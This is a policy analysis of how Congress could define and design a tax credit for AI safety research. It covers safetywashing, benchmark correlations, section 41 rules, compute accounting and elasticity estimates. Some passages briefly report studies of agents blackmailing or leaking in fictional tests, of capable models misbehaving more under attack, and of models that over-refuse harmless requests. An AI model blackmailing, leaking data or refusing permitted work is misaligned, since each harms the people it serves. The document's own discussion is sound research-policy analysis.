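| GCG | Resisting automated attacks on safeguards | −28.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer the user prefers | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with one another. Around half of the safety benchmarks tracked capability closely, so a developer could raise its scores on them by training a bigger model. Ren and colleagues use the term "safetywashing" for presenting such gains as safety progress. They trace it to the reputation of safety teams, whose papers others accept as safety work by default, to company public relations, and to researchers who frame capability work as safety to win grants. A tax credit would give companies another reason to label capability work as safety research.

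The choice of formula can determine the result. A model that is right 90 percent of the time and always states 90 percent confidence is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that is right 60 percent of the time and always states 60 percent confidence. But on the Brier score, a common measure where lower is better, the first gets 0.09 and the second 0.24, because the formula also rewards accuracy. Across chat models, Ren and colleagues found a 95.5 percent correlation between Brier scores and accuracy, compared with 20.1 percent for a measure of calibration error alone.

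These correlations compare whole models, so they can't show whether a particular project was safety research. For example, a project might improve truthfulness without making the model more capable. A low correlation also doesn't prove that a benchmark is good. The study left out transparency, which had no well-established benchmarks, and its models date from 2024 or earlier.

Later work has complicated the result. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 56 benchmarks on 53 models in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were often more closely related to capability tests than to each other, though the relationship was negative for privacy and unsafe behaviour. The overall findings held for models from before and after October 2024.

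One of their examples is the accuracy score on BBQ, a bias benchmark. In one question, Maria and John both go to the gym, and the model has to say who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly. BBQ accuracy correlated more closely with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests. Desai and colleagues report that BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies publish with a new commercial model.

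They also found that models that were better at refusing harmful requests tended to be worse at answering harmless ones. A subsidy that paid for refusals alone would reward a model that refused nearly everything. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) found a similar weakness in R-Judge, a test in which models label records of an AI agent's actions as safe or unsafe. A program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models tested.

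Safety looks more separate from capability in agents, which carry out tasks on their own. Wang and colleagues found that models with higher knowledge scores did better at retail customer service tasks, with a correlation of 0.60. The correlation between knowledge scores and avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios was −0.44 across 21 models and −0.16 across 40. Models from different developers also differed in safety when their knowledge scores were similar. The samples are small, and an apparent trade-off between two of the safety tests among seven models disappeared when the sample grew to 18.

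The review *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports that on several of the 40 benchmarks it covers, more capable models were easier to attack or misbehaved more. Another review, *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), notes that safety training reduced agents' weaknesses by much more than general improvement would predict. Safety research on agents therefore seems to achieve something that scaling alone does not, which strengthens the case for subsidising it.

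### Five ways to draw the line

A frontier developer might run five projects. The first uses human feedback to train a chatbot to be more helpful. The second reduces the mistakes a coding agent makes, and the third redesigns a chat app. The fourth develops a tool that searches a model's internal workings for signs of deception. The fifth tests whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

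| Project | ARI's list of topics | Purpose test | Agency approval | Outside attestation | Capability test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot training | Yes | Disputed | Safety part only | Safety part only | No |
| Coding agent | Yes | Disputed | No | No | No |
| App redesign | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Deception detector | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weapons test | Probably | Yes | Yes | Yes | Disputed |

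The answers for the agency and the outside reviewer assume that both apply the purpose test.

**A list of topics** is the easiest for a tax auditor to apply. ARI's version would count all five projects as safety research, so it would exclude very little. A shorter list would work better, but Congress would have to keep it up to date.

**A purpose test** covers research whose main aim is to reduce a danger that the law names. Congress could borrow wording from an amendment that the House Rules Committee (2026) posted in June. The amendment's definition of an AI security risk includes substantially helping someone develop chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapons, as well as the loss of control over critical infrastructure.

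The weapons test clearly qualifies, but a company's own documents are the main evidence of a project's purpose. The coding team could also claim to qualify by writing that unreliable code endangers power grids, and the chatbot team could do so by pointing to the crimes its model no longer helps with.

Under **prior approval**, an expert agency would judge each project before the company claims the credit, much as the Food and Drug Administration designates orphan drugs. The section 41 regulation already relies on another agency's judgment in one respect, by treating a patent granted by the Patent and Trademark Office (other than a design patent) as conclusive evidence that the company discovered technological information.

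A bill from Representative Kevin Kiley would give the National Academy of Sciences a similar role for grants. According to Congress.wiki's *Ensuring Safe and Ethical AI Development Through Safe AI Research Grants*, the academy would write guiding principles for AI research and design a programme to fund safe AI, but industry could have too much influence over the principles. The bill was referred to the House Science Committee on 3 December 2025, the last action listed in LegiScan's *Legislative Research*.

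Approval is slow and requires staff who understand the research. Developers also change their plans often, so an agency would do better to approve a year's programme at once rather than each experiment separately.

Under **outside attestation**, an independent reviewer would decide which research counts, examining the records at the end of the year and signing a statement for the tax return. A reviewer could split mixed projects, which a list can't do. In the RLHF example, the reviewer might approve $20 million of the $200 million. But the developer would choose and pay the reviewer. Delaney and colleagues warn that companies may prefer to hire whoever sets the easiest outside safety tests, and they point to financial auditors who were too lenient for the same reason.

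**A capability test** would compare a model's general abilities before and after the project, and the project would not qualify for the credit if they rose by more than a small margin. Results from Desai and colleagues suggest that the comparison would need only a few tests of knowledge and reasoning, since these rank models in much the same order. It would need separate tests of how well agents use tools, which knowledge tests don't measure.

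Such a test makes economic sense. Ren and colleagues argue that if a safety property improves with capability, more capable models will probably have it anyway, so researchers should work on the problems that remain. Agencies could use the same rule to allocate public money.

The test is a poor definition on its own, though. The app redesign passes because it doesn't change the model. Chatbot training fails only if the test measures helpfulness, and then its safety part fails too. The weapons test can also fail, because evaluators often train a model further or give it extra tools to find out how dangerous it could become. To avoid this, the rule would have to apply only to models that the company releases.

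The best approach would combine a short list of topics and a purpose test, both written into the law, with agency approval for large programmes and a capability test for projects that change a released model. Attestation could cover smaller claims, where a mistake costs the Treasury less.

### Which topics companies neglect

A definition can also steer money towards research that companies tend to skip. Delaney and colleagues sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Human feedback was the most common topic, followed by interpretability with 19 papers. Only two papers concerned safety by design, such as formal proofs that a system will behave in a certain way, and one concerned models deliberately trained to misbehave. None dealt with the risks of AI systems interacting with each other.

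Delaney and colleagues expected companies to keep neglecting these three topics, because they do little for reputation, regulatory compliance or products. The count leaves out unpublished work, and there could be a lot of it on defences that attackers might learn from.

In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked specialists which research was most needed. They invited 515 researchers, and 53 rated some of 105 research topics from 1 to 5 on two questions. The first was whether solving the problem would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. The second was whether an extra $10 million over two years would bring measurable progress. They multiplied the two average ratings to give each topic a score out of 25.

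Six of the ten highest-scoring topics concerned better tests for dangerous capabilities, which are not on ARI's list. Monitoring of AI agents scored 19.70 and was rated by nine people, the most for any topic in the top five. Research on interacting AI systems also ranked high and is the clearest case of a topic that experts value and companies had neglected.

The top-ranked topic, with a score of 21.25, was how new abilities emerge as models grow, though only three or four people rated it on each question. Developers also want to know this when planning their next model, so a credit would probably pay for work already under way. That would make it a poor use of a subsidy, even if the topic is a high priority for safety.

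Respondents considered eight other topics very important but too large for $10 million. These topics include protecting the supply chain for AI hardware and software, and understanding how models reason. A credit for large developers may suit them better than small grants.

Any list of neglected topics will quickly go out of date. In 2024, Delaney and colleagues found no company papers on controlling AI systems that a developer doesn't trust. Two years later, OpenAI was monitoring its own models at considerable cost. If Congress had written the 2024 gaps into the tax code, it might now be paying for precautions that at least one company takes without a subsidy. If the Treasury could revise the list every year or two, on the advice of an expert agency, Congress wouldn't have to pass a new law each time.

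## Setting the terms of a safety research tax credit

After defining safety research, Congress must still decide how much of the cost a company gets back, which costs count, and what the company must do in return. Section 41, the general research credit that dates from 1981, already covers most of these questions, but some of its rules suit AI safety badly.

### How the existing research credit works

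Companies get two kinds of tax relief for research, a deduction and a credit. Since 2025, section 174A of the tax code has let them deduct the full cost of domestic research in the year they spend the money. From 2022 to 2024 they had to spread that cost over five years, and they must still spread foreign research costs over 15 years, according to Tax Notes' *Demystifying Sections 174 and 174A After OBBBA* (2025).

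Companies therefore save much more tax in the first year on research done in the United States than on research done abroad. At the 21 percent tax rate, $100 million of research in California saves a company $21 million in that year's tax. The same research in London saves about $0.7 million in the first year, because the company must write off the cost over 15 years. Mondaq's *To Expense Or Amortize R&D, That Is The Question* explains that the write-off starts halfway through the year, so the company can deduct only a thirtieth of the cost in the first year.

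Companies can claim the credit in addition to the deduction. The Internal Revenue Code's *Credit for increasing research activities* gives them a choice of two methods. Under the regular method, the credit equals 20 percent of qualified research expenses above a base amount. The base amount is a percentage of the company's average sales over the previous four years. For a company that started after 1983, the percentage begins at 3 percent and later follows the company's own ratio of research to sales, up to a maximum of 16 percent. The base amount is always at least half of the current year's qualified expenses.

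That floor usually sets the base for AI developers because their research budgets are large compared with their sales. Under the percentage calculation, a developer with average sales of $100 million and $50 million of research would have a base of at most $16 million. The floor raises the base to $25 million, so the credit is 20 percent of the remaining $25 million, or $5 million.

The simplified method ignores sales. It pays 14 percent of research spending above half of the average for the previous three years. A company that spent $20 million, $30 million and $40 million in those years has an average of $30 million, and half of that is $15 million. If it spends $50 million this year, its credit is

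14% × ($50m − $15m) = $4.9m

A company that had no qualifying research in one of the three earlier years gets 6 percent of its current spending instead.

The simplified method rewards extra research at less than its 14 percent rate. An extra dollar of research earns a credit of 14 cents this year, but it also raises the three-year average by a third of a dollar, and therefore the base by a sixth of a dollar, in each of the next three years. At 14 percent, that reduces the company's credit by about 2.3 cents a year, or 7 cents in total. The net gain is about 7 cents without discounting and about 8 cents with a discount rate of 8 percent, because the losses come later than the gain.

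The regular method doesn't have this problem when the floor sets the base, because the floor depends only on the current year's spending. An extra dollar of research then earns 10 cents of credit and doesn't reduce later credits. A young developer that spends heavily on research may therefore do better with the regular method, although its formula is harder to follow.

Companies that claim the credit must also either reduce their deduction for the same spending by the amount of the credit or accept a smaller credit, according to Morgan Lewis' *New Section 174A Restores Domestic R&E Deductibility* (2025). Reducing the deduction by $4.9 million adds about $1 million in tax, so the credit in the example is worth about $3.9 million, or about 5.5 cents instead of 7.

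Finally, a company can use the credit only against tax it owes. The Congressional Research Service's *The General Business Credit* (2026) describes a limit on the combined total of 41 business credits. A corporation's credits can't exceed its income tax minus a quarter of its regular tax above $25,000. A company that owes $210 million can therefore use about $157.5 million of credits that year. It can carry unused credits back one year or forward up to 20.

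### Which costs count

| Cost | Share that counts | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | 100% | The employee does the research, or directly supervises or supports it |
| Supplies | 100% | Physical goods, but not land or equipment that wears out over several years |
| Rented computers | 100% | Someone else owns and runs them off site, and the company is not the primary user |
| The company's own computers | None | They are long-lived equipment |
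| Outside contractors | 65% | The company has a right to the results and pays even if the research fails |
| Nonprofit research consortium | 75% | The research is for the company and at least one unrelated company |
| Universities, small businesses and federal laboratories | 65%, or 100% for energy research | The conditions for contractors apply |

The IRS's *Qualified research expenses*, the regulation behind much of this table, counts only some wages as research expenses. It includes the pay of a machinist who makes a part for an experiment, but not that of a clerk who prepares the scientists' payroll or a manager two levels above the experiment, even if that manager is a scientist.

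Under the existing research credit, an employee's pay counts in proportion to the time spent on research, but all of it counts once that time reaches 80 percent. This is harmless when the remaining time goes to paperwork, but under a safety credit it could go to capability research. If a team earns $10 million and spends a fifth of its time on capability work, a 25 percent credit would apply to the full $10 million, and taxpayers would contribute $500,000 to making models more powerful. A safety credit should count only the pay for hours spent on safety research.

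Under the contracting rules, a company that hires outside testers can publish their results and keep the credit, because its right to the results doesn't have to be exclusive. But a payment that depends on success doesn't count, because the IRS treats it as the purchase of a product. A developer that pays outsiders a bounty for each flaw they find in its model would therefore probably get no credit for those payments, although bounties are a cheap way to find flaws.

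The higher share for consortia is the closest section 41 comes to rewarding shared safety research, but the benefit is small. On a $10 million payment, it adds $1 million of countable cost, worth $140,000 at the 14 percent rate. By contrast, a payment to an energy research consortium earns a flat 20 percent credit with no base amount. If Congress extended that provision to AI safety, a $10 million payment to a safety consortium would earn $2 million instead of about $1 million. This would take a short amendment, and the money would fund research that several developers can use.

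Companies can also earn a 20 percent credit on cash payments to universities for basic research, meaning original work with no specific commercial objective. For a company founded after 1983, half of each payment normally qualifies for this credit and the other half counts as contract research. On a $10 million payment, the company would earn $1 million from the first half and up to about $0.5 million from the second, before any effect on later years. It would earn about as much by doing the work with its own staff, so the tax code gives developers little reason to prefer either option for safety research.

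Section 41 also excludes several kinds of work that matter for safety. It leaves out research on a product after commercial production begins, so a study of how people misuse a released chatbot may not qualify unless the developer can tie it to its next model. It also excludes routine quality-control testing, research outside the United States, and social science research, which includes much of the work on how chatbots persuade or manipulate people. The exclusion for research funded by a grant or another company is worth copying because it keeps the government from paying for the same experiment twice.

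### Why a credit for all research doesn't favour safety

Safety and capability research earn the same credit per dollar when the money is spent on the same kinds of cost. At a long-run credit rate of 7 percent, a $1 million project of either kind costs $930,000 after the credit. The credit may lead the company to do more research overall, but it doesn't make safety research cheaper relative to capability research. If the company could also claim a 25 percent credit for safety research, the safety project would cost $680,000 and the capability project would still cost $930,000.

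How the two prices compare matters most when chips and skilled researchers are scarce, because managers must then choose between the projects. Making all research cheaper may even be harmful. In the race model of Jensen and colleagues, cheaper compute for every purpose lowers safety when better performance makes systems much harder to control.

Some companies may get far more from section 41 for building capability than any safety credit would offer. In September 2026 the New York Times reported that Meta had cut its 2025 tax bill by nearly $4 billion after telling the IRS that its AI data centres were a "giant experiment that could fail". *Meta claims billions in tax credits via AI 'experiment' classification*, Yeni Şafak's summary of the report, cites people familiar with Meta's operations who said the company had classified chips bought from Nvidia as experimental supplies. Meta replied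 that it had invested $57 billion in research the previous year and, like other companies of its size, used incentives that Congress had created. The saving was the largest research credit of any listed company that year, and about 400 times the credit in Haykel's example of a developer that spends $40 million on safety.

Deductions can't easily favour safety either. *Tax Levers For A Safer AI Future*, a 2025 draft article by Eyal-Cohen and Arbel, proposed reworking existing research incentives around safety, partly through faster write-offs for safety spending. When companies had to spread their research deductions over five years, deducting safety costs immediately would have been worth about 3.6 cents per dollar at an 8 percent discount rate. Since 2025, however, companies have been able to deduct all their domestic research costs immediately, so safety research can't get faster treatment.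 To favour safety, Congress would have to let companies deduct more than they spend on it or make them wait longer to deduct capability research. The second option would reverse a tax cut that Congress passed in 2025.

### The ARI proposal

Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes a tax credit that would pay 25 percent of qualifying investment, but only to developers that spend more on safety research than they did the year before. Developers would have to publish their findings, with redactions for security, and maintain a public safety framework. The credit would supplement the existing research credit and expire after ten years.

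The imaginary developer in Haykel's example, with $40 million of qualifying research, would save $10 million from a true credit but only $2.1 million from the tax exemption that Haykel describes. The proposal is also ambiguous about the threshold. Haykel applies the 25 percent to all $40 million, which suggests that passing last year's total makes all spending eligible. But Haykel also says the threshold is there to reward new investment instead of subsidising existing work, which fits better with paying only for the increase. If the developer spent $30 million the year before, the possible savings are:

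| | Credit | Tax-exempt income |
|---|---|---|
| All $40m counts | $10m | $2.1m |
| Only the $10m increase counts | $2.5m | $0.5m |

The most generous version of the credit pays about 19 times as much as the least generous one, so anyone estimating the proposal's cost or how much research it would produce has to choose a version first.

A credit that covers all of a company's spending once it exceeds last year's total creates a cliff, where a tiny difference in spending can decide the whole credit. A developer that spent $40 million last year gets nothing if it spends exactly $40 million this year, but just over $10 million if it spends $40.1 million. Its finance department would make sure it reached the higher figure.

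The cliff would also discourage large one-off projects. Suppose the developer raises its safety budget of about $40 million by $100,000 each year and collects a credit of about $10 million each time. Adding a $30 million project one year would increase that year's credit by $7.5 million but raise the next year's threshold to about $70 million. When its budget returned to about $40 million, the developer would lose the next $10 million credit, so the project would reduce its total credits by about $2.5 million.

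Paying only for the increase removes the cliff but leaves little incentive. An extra dollar of spending earns the developer 25 cents this year but raises next year's threshold by a dollar, which reduces next year's credit by 25 cents. At an 8 percent discount rate, the net gain is worth about 2 cents. The original research credit, which paid 25 percent of spending above the average of the previous three years, had a milder version of this problem. In 1989 Congress replaced that base with one tied to a company's past ratio of research to sales.

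The next table compares three developers that each spend $160 million on safety over four years. The steady developer spends $40 million every year. The alternating developer switches between $20 million and $60 million, as it did in earlier years. The growing developer spends $28 million, $36 million, $44 million and $52 million, after spending $4 million, $12 million and $20 million in the three years before.

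| Total credit over four years | Steady | Alternating | Growing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% of all spending, in years that beat the last one | $0 | $30m | $40m |
| 25% of the increase over last year | $0 | $20m | $8m |
| 25% of spending above half the three-year average | $20m | $21.7m | $28m |

Under both versions of ARI's threshold, the steady developer gets nothing, while the alternating developer collects $20 million or $30 million for the same amount of research simply by moving it between years. If ARI's credit pays only for increases, the alternating developer earns more than the growing one. The rule borrowed from section 41's simplified method treats all three developers more evenly, but it pays for a good deal of existing work, and an extra dollar of research earns 12.5 cents in the long run instead of 25.

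**A fixed base.** Congress could avoid most of this by tying the threshold to a past year that companies can no longer change. The base could be the share of research spending that a developer devoted to safety in 2025, multiplied by its current total research spending. A developer with a $1 billion research budget and a 2025 safety share of 6 percent would have a base of $60 million. If it spent $100 million on safety, it would earn 25 percent of the remaining $40 million, or $10 million, and would earn the same amount in each year that it repeated this spending. An extra dollar of safety research would earn 23.5 cents. An extra dollar of capability research would raise the base by 6 cents and reduce the credit by 1.5 cents, so the formula would also slightly discourage capability research.

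The drawback of a 2025 baseline is that no company recorded its safety spending that year under a legal definition, and some would claim it was very low. New developers would have no 2025 figure and would need an assumed share, as new companies do under section 41.

**Publication.** The publication rule does more for the public than the other conditions, because safety methods are most useful when other developers adopt them. It would also let outsiders check what the credit had paid for. The Treasury would have to decide what counts as publishing and set a deadline, since some papers won't be ready until months after the company files its tax return. A short blog post about a $10 million project shouldn't be enough, and a failed project should still qualify if the developer explains why it failed. Redaction is a harder problem, because publishing some research on defences would help attackers,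 but a company could also use security as an excuse to hide an embarrassing result.

Haykel would require the safety framework to cover risk assessment, security, incident response and human oversight, and to include "if-then" commitments, which state what the developer will do if a model crosses a dangerous threshold. This condition made more sense in March 2025 than it does now, because California has since made such frameworks compulsory for large developers. Haykel noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already had them, so the condition would now require little extra from the biggest companies. It would matter more if Congress overrode state AI laws without replacing them with federal duties. The IRS would also be a poor judge of whether a framework is adequate.

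ARI chose a ten-year limit for the credit so that companies could plan their investments and Congress would have to review the results. A deadline doesn't guarantee a serious review. The general research credit began as a temporary measure, and Congress extended it repeatedly before making it permanent in 2015. Ten years is also a long time to keep the same list of AI research topics, so the definitions need revising much sooner than the credit.

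### Taking the money back from unsafe developers

Eyal-Cohen and Arbel combine a credit for safety research with tax incentives for buyers of secure AI products and a fund for public safety work that draws on tax benefits taken back ("recaptured") from unsafe developers.

The tax scholar Doron Narotzki, who reviewed Eyal and Arbel's 2025 draft, describes a credit for verifiable spending on alignment, interpretability, testing against attacks and staff training in secure design. The draft models the credit on the one for rare-disease drugs, but a safety team has no equivalent to the regulator's approval that a drug company can show. Eyal and Arbel accept this difference and propose starting with broad categories of spending that the government can verify, then refining them. They argue that waiting for perfect measures would favour capability research.

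That is a reasonable position on measurement, but it relies heavily on enforcement. Broad categories make it easy to relabel other work as safety research, and Congress may find it hard to narrow them once companies have built the credit into their budgets. According to a summary on Arbel's website, the draft would have the IRS demand detailed safety documentation and use industry benchmarks to separate real safety work from safetywashing. Ren and colleagues found that around half of the safety benchmarks they studied mostly tracked general capability, so documentation is more useful than benchmarks.

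Under the draft, a developer would lose past tax benefits if its systems later caused a significant safety failure. Companies that deployed systems causing foreseeable harm could also owe a tax surcharge. The revenue would fund independent safety research and better benchmarks.

One precedent for recapture is the low-income housing credit, which an owner must partly repay if the building stops meeting the rules within 15 years. That rule is easier to enforce because an inspector can check whether a flat has a low-income tenant. To recapture a safety credit, the government would have to decide what counts as a significant failure, whether the developer or a customer caused it, and how many years of credits to take back. Congress would also have to extend the time the IRS has to reassess a tax return, which is normally three years.

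The size of the penalty also depends on which benefits can be recaptured. A developer that received $10 million a year in safety credits for five years would barely notice losing the $50 million, which is 5 percent of the damage from a $1 billion accident. If recapture also covered the general research credit, a company in Meta's position could lose nearly $4 billion for a single year. That would deter carelessness, and it would apply even to developers that never claimed the safety credit. If recapture covered only the safety credit, developers could avoid the risk by not claiming it, and those most likely to have an accident would have the most reason not to claim.

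A penalty that large gives a company a reason to hide accidents. Congress could weaken that incentive by letting a company keep part of its credits if it reports an accident promptly.

Attestation would give the government a simpler ground for recapture. A senior executive and an outside reviewer would each sign a statement describing the research and confirming how much of the spending was for safety. If the statement later proved false, the IRS could take back the credit without showing that anything had gone wrong with a model. This would address false claims, which are likely to be far more common than accidents, but it wouldn't make developers pay for accidents, which is the main purpose of Eyal-Cohen and Arbel's rule.

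### Developers that owe no tax

An ordinary credit does little for a company that loses money. *Letter to OpenAI from Senator Warren* cites a projection that OpenAI would burn more than $140 billion between 2024 and 2029. A company with losses on that scale probably owes little or no income tax. It could carry a safety credit forward for up to 20 years, but the delay reduces the credit's value. At a 10 percent discount rate, a $10 million credit used in five years is worth about $6.2 million today.

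Haykel suggests in a footnote that Congress could make the credit refundable, transferable or tradeable for developers in this position. If the credit is refundable, the Treasury pays cash to a company that owes too little tax to use it all, so the company would get the full $10 million at once. But the IRS may struggle to recover the money if the claim is false, and the public would see payments going to some of the most valuable private companies in the world.

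If the credit is transferable, the developer can sell it to a company that does owe tax. The buyer might pay $9.3 million for a $10 million credit, so $0.7 million of public money would go to a company that did no safety research. But the buyer would have a reason to check the claim before paying, which could be useful because its lawyers would ask for records that the IRS might never have time to read.

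According to the Congressional Research Service, tax-exempt organisations and state and local governments can already take certain clean-energy credits as payments, while other taxpayers can sell them for cash. Sellers can't carry a credit to another year and then sell it, which pushes companies to decide early whether to sell. A similar payment option for AI safety research would help nonprofit laboratories, which pay no income tax and so gain nothing from an ordinary credit.

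Section 41 also lets some small businesses use the research credit against payroll tax. According to PolicyRisk's *Credit for Increasing Research Activities*, a business can use up to $500,000 of its credit this way if it has less than $5 million in sales and had none more than five years ago. A start-up whose credit under the regular method equals 10 percent of its research spending would reach that limit by spending $5 million. This could support a young company that builds safety tests, but a frontier developer is far too large to qualify.

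Transferability looks like the better choice for a credit meant to change what the biggest developers do, because it reaches companies with losses and doesn't rely on the IRS alone to catch bad claims.

### Owned and rented chips

Computing is one of the largest costs of AI research, and section 41 deals with it through a rule written for mainframes. The Tax Adviser's *R&D credits and the computer rental rules time forgot* traces the rule to 1986, when Congress stopped giving the credit for most rented equipment but kept it for computers, partly to help small businesses that couldn't afford to buy them. The Treasury added the three conditions in the table above in 1989. Nobody has revised them since, and the Treasury has never defined "primary user".

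A company that rents time on a shared cloud can meet the conditions fairly easily. For security and performance, a frontier developer often reserves a large block of chips in someone else's data centre for months. If "primary user" means more than half of the use, as The Tax Adviser suggests it might, that developer does not meet the conditions.

In June 2026 OpenAI asked the Treasury to modernise the rule. The law professor Andrew Leahey supported the request in *OpenAI’s Call for Modernized R&D Credit Rule Makes Perfect Sense* (Bloomberg Tax, 2026). Leahey argues that the rule exists to stop a company from renting its own computer back to itself, and that reserving capacity is different. Leahey proposes presuming that a company is buying a service if the provider owns, runs and maintains the equipment off site and bears the risks of ownership. The Treasury could still reject the claim if,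 for example, the company would lose money when the hardware fell in value.

The present rule could be a particular problem for safety research. OpenAI's Superalignment team couldn't get enough chips because it had to compete with other teams for them, and one remedy would be to reserve a cluster for safety research. But the company would then be the cluster's primary user under section 41 and could lose the credit. The cost could qualify if the safety team used a shared cloud instead.

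Leahey's proposed rule would help developers that rent chips, but it would still exclude the chips that many large developers also own. A safety credit could treat rented and owned chips alike by counting the hours they spend on qualifying work. Suppose a developer expects to use a $30,000 chip for four years, and its safety team has the chip for one month. That month's share of the cost is $625, so a 25 percent credit would be worth about $156. If the developer could instead treat the whole chip as an experimental supply, as Meta reportedly did, it would collect $7,500 and could then use the chip for capability research for the other 47 months.

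The Treasury would also have to choose the price per hour of computing. If an hour costs a developer $1.50 on its own chips and $3 in the cloud, a 25 percent credit based on the cloud price would pay 75 cents, half of the developer's cost. The credit should therefore use the developer's own cost, including electricity. Section 41 normally treats electricity as overhead unless the research needs an extraordinary amount of it.

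### Research done by AI agents

The rules on wages assume that people do the research. Anthropic has reported that its model Claude leads about a quarter of the company's AI research and development, and a credit based on wages will cover less of the cost as that share grows.

If Congress copied section 41's list of eligible costs, a safety research credit could give a developer about seven times as much for using people as for using AI agents, even if the agents did better work. On a $10 million project, a developer that spent $7 million on researchers and $3 million on cloud computing that met the rental conditions could count the full amount, and a 25 percent credit would be worth $2.5 million. If the developer instead spent $1.4 million on a smaller team supervising AI agents and $8.6 million on its own computing to run them, only the $1.4 million would count, and the credit would be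 $350,000.

Other parts of section 41 are unclear when agents do the work. The regulation defines direct support as help for "persons" who do or supervise research, so an engineer who keeps a group of agents running may not qualify on a literal reading. A payment to an outside company whose agents carry out a study could count as contract research at 65 percent or as rented computing at 100 percent. Under the regulation published by eCFR, using computers doesn't by itself show that a company has done qualified research, so a developer can't show it just by pointing to thousands of experiments its agents ran.

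Counting compute would fix the bias towards spending on people but make the credit easier to inflate. An agent can generate thousands of slightly different safety tests overnight, each with a plausible description of its purpose, and the IRS couldn't review them one by one. A sensible rule would require a named researcher to approve a plan before the agents start and to record what the company learned at the end. The credit would then apply to the compute that the plan covered. Agents could also help auditors by sorting a developer's records, but an audit shouldn't rely on the developer's own model to classify the developer's spending.

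### Caps and audits

A cap limits the cost to taxpayers, but it also removes the incentive for companies that already spend enough to reach it. With a 25 percent credit and a cap of $50 million per company, a developer reaches the cap at $200 million of qualifying spending. One that already spends $300 million would receive $50 million and get nothing for spending more. The largest developers, which have the best access to frontier models, would be the most likely to exceed the cap. A high base amount is a better way to save money, because the credit would then pay for new work but not existing work.

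If Congress wants to cap the credit's total cost, it could set a national budget and have an expert agency divide it among approved programmes. The credit would then work more like a grant, and developers couldn't be sure of the money when they planned their research.

Any limit or base amount needs rules against shifting work between related companies. Section 41 treats companies under common control as one taxpayer. Without a similar rule, a developer could move its safety team into a new subsidiary with no history of safety spending and claim that all the team's spending was new.

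Section 41 also addresses relabelling by requiring a company to count past research the same way as current research when it calculates its base. Suppose a developer with a $1 billion research budget reported $60 million of safety spending last year and relabels $40 million of reliability work as safety research this year. Its safety spending appears to rise to $100 million, and a 25 percent credit on the increase would pay $10 million for no additional safety research. If the developer must also add the reliability work to last year's figure, the increase and the credit disappear.

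The IRS is already asking for more detail on claims for the research tax credit. Meadows (2026) warns accountants in *Section G is Here* that keeping the credit becomes much harder starting with 2026 tax returns. In Section G of the claim form, companies break down their research by product or process. A safety credit could use the same form, with a line for each project that lists its purpose, staff costs, chip hours and resulting paper.

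Chip hours are the easiest of these to audit. Developers schedule large computing jobs through software that records who ran each job and for how long. If a developer had to label each job as safety or capability before it ran, an auditor could pick a sample and ask the researchers what the jobs were for. Anthropic's convention of counting evenly balanced work as capability would settle many doubtful cases. Staff time would be harder to check, because researchers move between projects and few keep timesheets.

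## Estimating how much extra research a credit buys

Good audits can confirm that a developer did the safety research it claimed a credit for, but they can't show whether it would have done the work without the credit. Economists have studied that question for decades for general research credits, and their methods and results can help Congress guess what a safety credit would achieve.

### Elasticity and extra research per dollar

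The central number is the elasticity of research spending with respect to its cost, the percentage by which spending rises when the cost falls by 1 percent. With an elasticity of 1, a 10 percent cut in cost raises spending by 10 percent. Economists usually write the elasticity with a minus sign because cost and spending move in opposite directions, but only the size matters here.

Suppose a developer would spend an amount S on safety research without any credit. If the credit rate is c and the elasticity is e, a credit on all safety spending raises it to S × (1 + e × c). The Treasury loses c times that total, so

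extra research per dollar of lost revenue = e / (1 + e × c)

If safety research spending would be $100 million without a credit, a 25 percent credit with an elasticity of 1 would raise it to $125 million. The credit would cost $31.25 million and produce $25 million of new research, or 80 cents per dollar of credit. Additionality, the share of total spending that is new, would be 20 percent, and dividing that by the credit rate gives the same 0.8. With an elasticity of 0.3, the credit would produce only about 28 cents of new research per dollar.

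| Elasticity | Spending with the credit | Lost revenue if all spending counts | Extra research per dollar | Lost revenue if only the increase counts | Extra research per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | $107.5m | $26.9m | 0.28 | $1.9m | 4 |
| 0.5 | $112.5m | $28.1m | 0.44 | $3.1m | 4 |
| 1 | $125m | $31.25m | 0.80 | $6.25m | 4 |
| 2 | $150m | $37.5m | 1.33 | $12.5m | 4 |
| 4 | $200m | $50m | 2.00 | $25m | 4 |

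The formula is an approximation that works best for small credits. If the elasticity stays at exactly 1 as the cost falls by 25 percent, spending rises to $133 million and the ratio is 1.0. Small differences between published ratios therefore mean little.

When the credit covers only the increase over a fixed base, the Treasury pays 25 cents for each new dollar of research, so the ratio is 4 at every elasticity. The amount of new research still depends on the elasticity, and at 0.3 it is just $7.5 million.

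The ratio of 4 also depends on the base matching what the developer would have spent anyway, and AI budgets grow too fast for a fixed dollar base to keep up. Suppose the developer would have doubled its safety spending to $200 million without a credit, and the credit raises it to $250 million. If the base is still $100 million, the Treasury pays $37.5 million for $50 million of new research, a ratio of 1.33. A base that rises with the company's total research budget would stay much closer to what the developer would have spent anyway. Setting the base too high is also a mistake. With a $100 million base, a developer that planned to spend $60 million would have to add $40 million before it earned any credit, and it would probably ignore the credit.

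A credit with a ratio below 1 isn't necessarily wasteful. Rao and Simcoe point out in *Tax Incentives for Research & Development* that research with large benefits to others can justify a subsidy bigger than the research it produces. The lost revenue also goes to the company rather than disappearing. That is less reassuring for a frontier developer than for companies in most industries, because the developer can spend the money on capability research.

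### What studies of research credits found

Comparing companies with high and low credit rates gives the wrong answer, because a company's rate depends on how much it spends. Rao and Simcoe imagine a 20 percent credit on only the first $100 of research. The credit might encourage small spenders, but the biggest spenders would get nothing for their next dollar, so credits would seem to discourage research. The better studies use a change in the law that made research cheaper for some companies than for others.

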